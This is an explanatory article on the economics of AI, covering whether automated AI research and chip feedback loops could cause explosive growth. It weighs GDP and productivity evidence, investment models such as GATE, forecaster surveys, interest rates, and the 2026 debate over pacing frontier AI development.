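In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each model with one only slightly older. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the lab tested them at 10²⁵ FLOP instead, they would be 2.5 times as efficient.

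Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, correcting the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter, enough to reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9. These numbers are only illustrative and don't establish that the true r is below 1, but the estimates are so close to that threshold that even a modest bias could determine which side they fall on. The bias could be larger in estimates that compare models many years apart.

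Cunningham and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that labs may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year. If their supply of compute were fixed, labs would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

There is also some direct evidence of diminishing returns. METR had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. This was a single run on one heavily studied problem, but the result is what one would expect if agents quickly find the easy improvements and then get stuck.

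### Feedback through chips and money

AI could also help to design better chips, and the income it generates could pay for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that growth would become explosive if AI took over 13% of tasks in every part of the economy, including research, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because returns to chip research have diminished more slowly than returns to research in other fields.

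The column draws on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that also simulates a faster path. If AI did all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, the paper's model would reach a singularity within six years.

The thresholds are this low largely because the calculation uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so the work still left to people never becomes a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti estimate that elasticity at 0.3. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but argue that AI could overcome them by taking on new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

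In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two chip loops have better odds but are slower, because they need new factories and equipment. Only the software loop could make the largest clusters unnecessary. The chip loops would reward investment in chips, though not necessarily in the chips companies are buying now.

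### What Anthropic's figures measure

AI already does much of the work inside frontier labs. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to productivity. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but reported being only about four times as productive. Technical workers in a broader METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

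The 26% figure comes closer to measuring research. Anthropic divided its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and used its own models to rate how far Claude had automated it. Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the company published only the totals. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, model development would go only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if Claude also speeds up the remaining work or does research that staff would never have had time for, or smaller if staff spend much of the saved time checking results.

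The figure also doesn't measure the quality of Claude's research. Some evidence suggests that AI systems are getting better at research judgement. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models. But GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

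METR's October finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mainly because of research done by AI, is the most direct evidence that the feedback loop has begun. Faster progress alone would not show this, because progress had already sped up well before AI did much of the labs' research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

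Even if using AI for research has doubled the pace of AI progress, each improvement may not speed up the next enough to keep progress accelerating. Progress could stay at twice its old speed, or slow again as improvements become harder to find. Anthropic's computing power was also growing quickly during the period METR studied, so the result does not show how fast its models would have improved on a fixed set of chips.

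## What do the economic figures show so far?

Companies raise measured growth when they build data centres, and AI may raise it further by helping people get more done in an hour. Construction adds to GDP even if the data centres never prove useful, so only the gains from use bear directly on the case for explosive growth. American statistics already show the construction clearly, but they show little sign of gains from use.

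### How a data centre enters GDP

Statisticians can calculate GDP from what people spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because the other categories, such as investment, include goods made abroad. Suppose a company pays $4 million for a rack of AI chips, and $3 million of that goes to factories in Taiwan and Mexico. Investment rises by $4 million and imports by $3 million, so American GDP rises by only $1 million. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that American investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 104% in the first quarter of 2025, while imports of computers grew at 236%.

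Growth also depends on how much spending changes from one year to the next. A company that spends $100 billion on American construction two years running raises GDP in both years but adds nothing to growth in the second. The build-out can therefore keep adding to growth only while annual spending keeps rising.

### From 92% of growth to "basically zero"

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only 4% of GDP. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, later said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, as Gizmodo reported. He attributed this to the US importing most of its AI equipment, according to Futurism.

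Furman's figure measures demand without subtracting imports and includes ordinary office computers and software. Furman doubted that the economy would have barely grown without this investment, according to Fortune (2025). Some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other projects.

A share of growth is also misleading when growth is close to zero. The next table shows the contribution of technology investment after subtracting imports. The 2025 figures up to September are from Carpinelli and colleagues. The last two rows use estimates by Federal Reserve economists that cover a slightly different set of spending, as reported in Axios' *AI's hidden boost* (2026).

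| Quarter | US growth, annual rate | Net contribution, percentage points | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | −0.6% | 0.3 | – |
| Second, 2025 | 3.8% | 0.6 | 16% |
| Third, 2025 | 4.3% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 0.2% | 0.14 | 70% |
| First, 2026 | 2.1% | 0.73 | 35% |

AI investment added the fewest percentage points to growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, but its share of growth was largest that quarter. Its contribution was 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports.

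The estimates between Furman's and Hatzius's are the best supported. Carpinelli and colleagues put the net contribution at about 20% of growth in the first nine months of 2025, though their quarterly figures average closer to 15%. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* gives 0.4 percentage points for the whole year, or about a fifth of growth, and 0.6 points after correcting for undermeasurement. One possible source of undermeasurement is the trade figures, which may miss some of the income that American companies such as Nvidia earn from designing chips made in foreign factories.

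The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. The government first estimated 3.4%, then raised the figure because of stronger consumer spending and business investment, including the AI build-out (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). In the first estimate, investment in computers grew at a rate of 37.4% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

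Growth still came mostly from consumer spending, which is about two thirds of GDP and grew at a rate of 4.2%, contributing about 2.8 percentage points. Trade subtracted 3.2 points, partly because of imported chips and servers, according to a Chinese financial news report by 牛 (2026), *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*. Consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier. *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* warns that an overheating economy and one whose capacity is growing can look identical in the data for years.

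Data centres contribute to GDP again once they open. A consumer's chatbot subscription counts directly, as does a sale to a foreign company. But if an American carmaker pays for AI, the payment is a cost of making cars, and GDP rises only if the carmaker produces more or better cars. Carpinelli and colleagues think that sales of computing could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has, because cloud companies list prices of $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent a rack that costs $4.5 million to install. At the rent of $4.30 per chip-hour used earlier, a rack would bring in only $2.7 million a year.

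### Productivity and adoption

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau raised the figure to 2.4% in December in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from a weak 1.5% in the previous business cycle and close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

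AI may not be the main reason for recent productivity growth. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found that total factor productivity had barely changed. Businesses were getting more from equipment they already had, for example by running factories longer and filling more hotel rooms. Productivity is growing faster in industries that use AI heavily, but it already was before the pandemic. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, also found no clear change in the gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI.

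About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Adoption is still growing, but in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

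### Following the work to its result

Software is the best place to look for gains from using AI, because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed.

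The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. He and colleagues estimated how much of this rise was due to AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. Two other methods, which compared users only with developers who had not yet started, gave gains of 14% and 18%. Neither was clearly different from zero, though these methods can understate an effect that grows with use.

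The typical pull request also became larger, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo more changes than before, which is reassuring about obvious faults but is little evidence of the added code's value. This company also paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged experiments, so most firms would probably gain less.

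In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

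| Measure | Change after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

People still have to review code and decide what to release, so the gain from AI shrinks at each stage. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Counting releases may understate the gain, because each release could contain more improvements than before.

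Demirer and colleagues also found that developers launched more apps across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. More recently, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.5 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier, but it could not establish how much more usable software resulted.

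A rough calculation shows how large gains on individual tasks can be hard to see in national figures. If the 16% of employees who use AI every day did 20% more tasks, and the whole gain reached final output, national output would rise by about 3%. If only a sixth of the gain did, as in the GitHub data (30% compared with 180%), output would rise by 0.5%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.2 percentage points a year, smaller than December's revision to the productivity figure.

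*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

An improvement like this can abruptly change the economics of freelance work. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, while having AI attempt it and carefully checking the result costs $150. A client who tries AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails would pay $1,125 on average at a success rate of 2.5%, but $737 at 41.3%. AI saves money only when it succeeds more than 15% of the time, so the best models have only recently become worth trying on such projects, and national figures for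 2026 could hardly show the effect yet. However, the index covers projects that a client has already defined, and most jobs also involve working out what needs doing.

### AI output that grows 24-fold a year

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) argue that ordinary statistics miss most of AI's growth. They calculate how many hours of chip time the electricity used by American AI data centres would power, then multiply by rental prices. By this method, spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 144% a year. They assume that half the computing serves users and half goes to research and training.

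Korinek and McKelvey then adjust for quality. For inference, they track the price of the cheapest model at each level of test performance. The price per token fell by 97% a year, but models also used 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much. For training, they assume that better algorithms make the same compute about three times as productive each year. With these adjustments, inference output grew about 39-fold a year and training output about ninefold, for an average of 24-fold, or growth of about 2,300% a year. They estimate that the companies' revenue grew far less, at about 144% a year, by assuming that it rises in line with spending on computing.

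The result depends heavily on the price index. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a proper index must cover the whole range of quality and allow for errors in measuring it, not just follow the cheapest model at a fixed level of performance. It cites an OECD index of AI prices that fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year. Using that index for inference, AI output would have grown about sevenfold a year, which is still extraordinary but less than a third of the original multiple.

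Quality-adjusted output also differs from value to users. If the price of an answer falls from $1 to 6 cents and a firm asks 16 times as many questions, its bill hardly changes, but the measure counts 16 times as much output. The firm presumably asked its most important questions first, so the additional answers are worth less than the earlier ones. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain.

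If all the quality gains had passed directly into final output, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey present these as upper limits and do not think mismeasurement distorts headline growth much today. Most AI output is an input to other businesses. If AI helps a carmaker build more cars, GDP includes the cars even if statisticians badly underestimate the AI.

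GDP is a poor measure of how quickly AI is improving but a reasonable measure of explosive growth, which concerns total output. It could become less reliable if AI replaced many workers whose output is hard to measure, such as teachers or consultants. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) proposes that governments publish separate accounts for AI alongside GDP.

### Delay, mismeasurement or small effects?

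New technologies often take decades to raise productivity, as electricity did in factories. Measured productivity can fall at first, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. If ten of a firm's 100 workers spend a year redesigning its work around AI, the firm produces 10% less with the same hours, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. If the new methods make everyone 20% more productive the next year, measured productivity then rises by a third.

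The software company's record fits this explanation. Developers gained more as they used AI more, and their output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones. Electricity similarly helped redesigned factories most. If delay is the main explanation, productivity growth should pick up first in industries that use AI heavily, and then nationally, perhaps reaching the 3% a year of the late 1990s by around 2030. A delay as long as electricity's would push much of the gain into the 2040s.

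GDP misses some of AI's contribution, but probably too little to hide a transformation. Goldman Sachs estimated in September 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to the American economy since 2022, of which official GDP included only $45 billion (Fortune, 2025). The missing $115 billion amounts to about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. GDP also leaves out most of the benefit people get from free chatbots. If mismeasurement is the main reason GDP growth looks ordinary, it will stay ordinary while free services keep improving, and statisticians will revise past growth upwards as price indexes improve.

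The effects may also be small, as Acemoglu expects. The flat profits in the survey and the unchanged use of new apps support this view. If it is right, productivity should grow by around 2% a year through 2030, and the gap between industries that use AI heavily and the rest should change little. The boost from construction would also fade once spending on data centres levelled off.

Delay is the most convincing of the three explanations for now, because the studies of programmers ended before the latest models came out and the Remote Labor Index has risen so much since then. But a long delay and a small effect look almost the same in the early years. If productivity growth typically differs from its average by about 1.5 percentage points in any one year, a lasting increase of one point would take about nine years to stand out clearly, while an increase of five points would stand out within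 a year.

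## How much investment would be rational, and what do forecasters expect?

Weak productivity figures do not make the spending irrational, because investors are also paying for a chance at a very large prize. Employers worldwide pay about $50 trillion a year in wages, according to Potlogea and Ho, and the owners of AI that could do nearly all work might collect part of that sum. A simple formula gives the most that such a chance is worth today:

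value = p × s × $50 trillion / (r × (1 + r)^d)

Here p is the chance that AI automates nearly all work, s is the share of wages that investors keep after paying for chips and electricity, r is the yearly return they require, and d is the number of years until this income starts. The formula treats the income as permanent once it starts. The table sets r at 10%.

| Chance | Share kept | Wait | Value today |
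|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 years | $1.9 trillion |
| 1% | 10% | 10 years | $0.19 trillion |
| 10% | 2% | 10 years | $0.39 trillion |
| 10% | 10% | 5 years | $3.1 trillion |
| 10% | 10% | 20 years | $0.7 trillion |
| 30% | 20% | 5 years | $18.6 trillion |

On the June figures, the first row is close to what the five hyperscalers will spend in 2026 and 2027 combined. A one-in-ten chance of keeping a tenth of the world's wages could therefore justify those two years of spending, even if current products earned nothing.

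Small changes in the assumptions can reverse that conclusion. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. At that share, the payoff would not cover even 2026's investment. Assuming a 10% chance rather than a 1% chance also changes the answer tenfold, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which is right.

The formula also counts the full value of automation, while a company deciding whether to build another data centre should count only the value that data centre would add. If automation would arrive anyway in year 10 and extra spending only brought it forward to year 9, that spending would be worth about $190 billion using the first row's figures.

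### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the same choice in much more detail. In the model, an imaginary planner runs the world economy and decides each year how much output to consume and how much to invest, to maximize the value people get from consumption over time. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three parts.

The first part turns money into effective compute. The planner can buy chips or pay for research into better chips or algorithms. Better chip designs improve only the chips made afterwards, while better algorithms get more out of every chip already running. Research has diminishing returns, and rapid expansion of the chip stock costs extra.

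The second part converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. That share stays at its starting level until the largest training run passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks, until AI can do them all. Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast review by the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, gives the default settings as 10% of tasks automated at the start and 100% at 10³⁶ FLOP. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure chosen here for simplicity, each tenfold increase would add 9 percentage points, and AI could do 55% of tasks at 10³¹ FLOP.

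The planner uses the rest of the compute to run "digital workers", much like the AI workers in the growth models described earlier, and decides how many to assign to each task.

The third part turns work into output:

Y = A × W^(1−a−m) × K^a × F^m

W is all the work that people and AI do, K is ordinary capital, and F is land and other resources in fixed supply. The elasticity of substitution between tasks in W is about 0.61. A, the technology outside AI, stays constant. The planner then invests part of the output in more compute, and the loop starts again.

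With the model's default settings, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI's shorter account gives nearly $20 trillion. The five hyperscalers spent $381 billion that year on AI and everything else combined. The model's figure is so large partly because its planner is certain that full automation will come and counts the benefits to everyone. The formula above gives $193 trillion for a ten-year wait when the chance of full automation and the share of benefits counted are both 100%.

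Growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and exceeds 30% a year once AI can do 50 to 70% of them. Automation happens fast enough that the bottlenecks do not prevent this. Suppose AI did unlimited amounts of 30% of tasks, displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, and labour's exponent in the equation was 0.6. Output would rise by about 72% before any extra investment. That is growth of 20% a year if the automation takes three years, but less than 4% if it takes 15.

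### Does GATE survive its own forecast?

GATE's default run projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, called this "extremely unlikely", and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. The projection also depends on the investment that the model's planner would have chosen. Actual spending in 2025 was about a 65th of that amount, so there is no reason to expect the projected growth.

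Epoch AI's team tried to make the model more realistic with three additions. In the first, the planner sees only a tenth of the effect of research spending, much as a company ignores the benefits to its competitors. In the second, investors think there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. Together, these two cut the initial investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still far above actual spending. The third keeps displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three additions, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

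Potlogea and Ho take these results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the gap between the model's level of investment and actual investment. The simplest explanation is that investors doubt the model's assumption that enough compute will eventually automate every task.

Benzell and Fradkin's strongest criticism concerns this assumption. Even with the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed, Benzell still got growth of 10% a year by 2030. A model that always produces a takeoff is poor evidence that a takeoff is likely. Another outside review, published by Epoch AI, praises the treatment of chips and algorithms but objects to the model's assumption that people and AI complement each other in a fixed way throughout. In practice, an AI system that starts as an expert's assistant may later replace the expert.

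GATE leaves out shortages of training data and the cost of robots, which would slow growth, and scientific progress outside AI, which would speed it up. Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the results are conditional on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts. GATE is more useful for showing why a planner would spend heavily before automation produced much than for estimating how much anyone should spend.

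### What the spending implies about companies' beliefs

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, starting from what companies are spending and calculating how productive AI would have to be to justify it.

The five hyperscalers invested $155 billion in 2022. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that sum just replaced the losses, they owned about $620 billion of it. Over 2024–2027 they will invest an estimated $2,452 billion. Part of this replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest enlarges the stock by a multiple m:

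m = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

In the model, the most profitable amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. Companies that want 2.7 times as much equipment must therefore believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen 2.7-fold. The AI sector began at about 3% of the economy, so this adds about 5% to GDP by 2030.

The larger figures depend on further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter give a 50% chance of another jump in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

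| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average is about 26%, or a little over 3 percentage points of extra growth a year for seven years. But Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% chances to represent maximum uncertainty, and only the 5% comes from the investment data. The 5% also depends on an estimate for 2027. If spending that year only matched the June forecast for 2026, the implied jump would fall from 2.7-fold to 2.4-fold.

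Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate growth after 2030. The dividends of large American companies were about 1% of their share prices in May 2026. If investors required a return of 8%, they must have expected dividends to grow by about 7% a year forever. Wachter and Wachter attribute all this growth to AI, which implies a 4% chance of another jump each year and eventual growth of about 7% a year for the whole economy. This growth estimate is probably too high, because companies also buy back shares, which raises the dividend on each remaining share without raising total dividends.

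The method assumes that the companies are not mistaken. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or that several companies could each be building for a market only one of them can win. They repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only winner, and the implied jump ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This rules out the simple explanation that the figure is high because each company expects to win the whole market, but the figure still measures what managers believe.

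### What economists and forecasters expect

Most economists expect far less growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about American growth. Economists gave a 14% chance, and superforecasters 13%, to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory.

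| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2045–2049, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The last column, which is the most informative, shows that the median economist expects that two decades after machines overtake people at most work, growth will be like that of the 1990s. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips as reasons. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they differed on what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed on how fast AI would improve.

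However, a median forecast can leave out the outcome that matters most to investors. Someone who sees a 95% chance of 2.5% growth and a 5% chance of 30% growth has a median forecast of 2.5% but an average of 3.9%. The case for spending heavily depends on that 5% chance. Economists were also much less certain about growth in the rapid scenario, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for the late 2040s.

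The forecasts may also be out of date, since Karger and colleagues published them in March, before AI's results in mathematics later in the year. A second panel answered questions in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and superforecasters expected it in 2047. The survey's strict definition required AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

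The same panel also expected the length of the longest software task that AI could finish with 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. AI had made most of the expected progress with more than seven months left in the year. This suggests that the experts were too cautious about 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2050.

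### Would explosive growth show up in interest rates?

Bond prices also reflect the forecasts of people with money at stake. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief should raise interest rates, because borrowers have to offer more to attract savings, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). Inflation-adjusted rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

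In the simplest version of the theory:

real interest rate = impatience + growth

With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 30% in ten years and stay there, the yearly real rate on a 30-year bond would be about 22%. In May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, the US government was paying 2.7% above inflation on its 30-year bonds.

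That is strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence about whether they see a small chance of it. The next table applies the same theory to investors who are unsure.

| Chance of explosive growth from year 10 | Rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A bond's payment is worth almost nothing to someone already made rich by explosive growth. A buyer who sees a 5% chance of explosive growth will therefore pay about 5% less for the bond. Over 30 years, that discount raises the annual yield by less than 0.2 percentage points, which other influences on interest rates easily hide. Low rates are therefore compatible with the one-in-ten chance that could justify two years of hyperscaler spending.

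The theory is also open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on the kind of growth people expect. They might spend more now if they expected existing goods to become cheap, but save more if they expected AI to create something new and expensive, such as a treatment for ageing. Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that reach opposite results. In one, people compete to own a share of AI before it replaces their wages, which drives rates up. In the other, rates fall to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

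Uncertainty about growth can also hold interest rates down, because cautious people save more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, if investors are moderately cautious, safe rates rise by only about half a percentage point even when AI comes to dominate the economy, and the extra return investors demand on shares rises by about 3 points.

Changes in interest rates around particular events might be more informative than their level. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reports a study of bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, which in the standard theory means investors came to expect less growth or less danger. The sample ends before AI's rapid progress in 2025 and 2026.

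### Private gains and public costs

Even perfectly informed investors could spend the wrong amount from society's point of view. Racing to be first pushes spending up. Suppose AGI is worth $1 trillion to whoever builds it first, and any of five equally matched labs could build it for $200 billion. Each lab's one-in-five chance of winning is worth $200 billion, so each can justify spending that much. Together they spend $1 trillion, the entire value of the prize, and $800 billion of that duplicates work.

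Investors spend less on AI when they cannot capture all of its benefits. If a cheap AI tutor helps a million children, the lab earns only the subscriptions. Fradkin guesses that this effect is larger than the effect of racing, so labs invest too little overall. Benzell puts more weight on duplication and would divide GATE's training compute by the number of leading labs. Neither offers a measurement, and the balance could differ between training, which labs duplicate, and inference, which serves different customers.

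The rational level of investment also depends on the harm AI does to other people. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI to a standard model of the economy and climate. Under weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 if its economic effect resembles that of earlier computers, and 0.8°C if it resembles that of an industrial revolution. The damage cancels about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and a quarter in the second. With the best carbon tax, it cancels less than 4% in both. Pollution is therefore a stronger argument for taxing carbon than for building fewer data centres. In the same model, the best rate of AI investment under weak climate policy is 3% to 5% of output in 2100, far below GATE's 24% for 2025.

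Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) weighs the growth from advanced AI against the risk that it kills everyone. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. People currently value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so a 1% risk is as bad as losing about 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so using AI is worthwhile at first.

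As people grow richer, they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. They should stop once they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls.

| If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
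| Half as much | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

If the risk were 2% a year, it would cost the equivalent of 12% of consumption, and people should not use AI at all. But AI that also cured diseases could justify much more risk, because it would save lives as well as endanger them. The result depends heavily on a yearly risk that nobody can measure. The model also includes only two options, stopping or going ahead, though a society could go more slowly or pay for safety research. Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in making AI safe.

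An investor would die in such a catastrophe too, but has no financial reason to consider the deaths of the other eight billion people. Competition between labs makes this worse, because a lab that slows down alone gives up profit while its rivals keep creating most of the risk.

### The dispute over pacing

Leaders of the frontier labs made much the same argument in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to slow automated AI research. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk.

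In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI act as its developers intend). He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, and that let governments block risky training. The laws would also make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

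Such a delay costs little if everyone observes it. At a required return of 10%, waiting six weeks reduces the value of future AI income by about 1.1%. Governments often use much lower rates to value the future, and at 2% the loss is about 0.2%. The wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than that.

A delay by one lab achieves much less. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its rivals have not agreed to wait.

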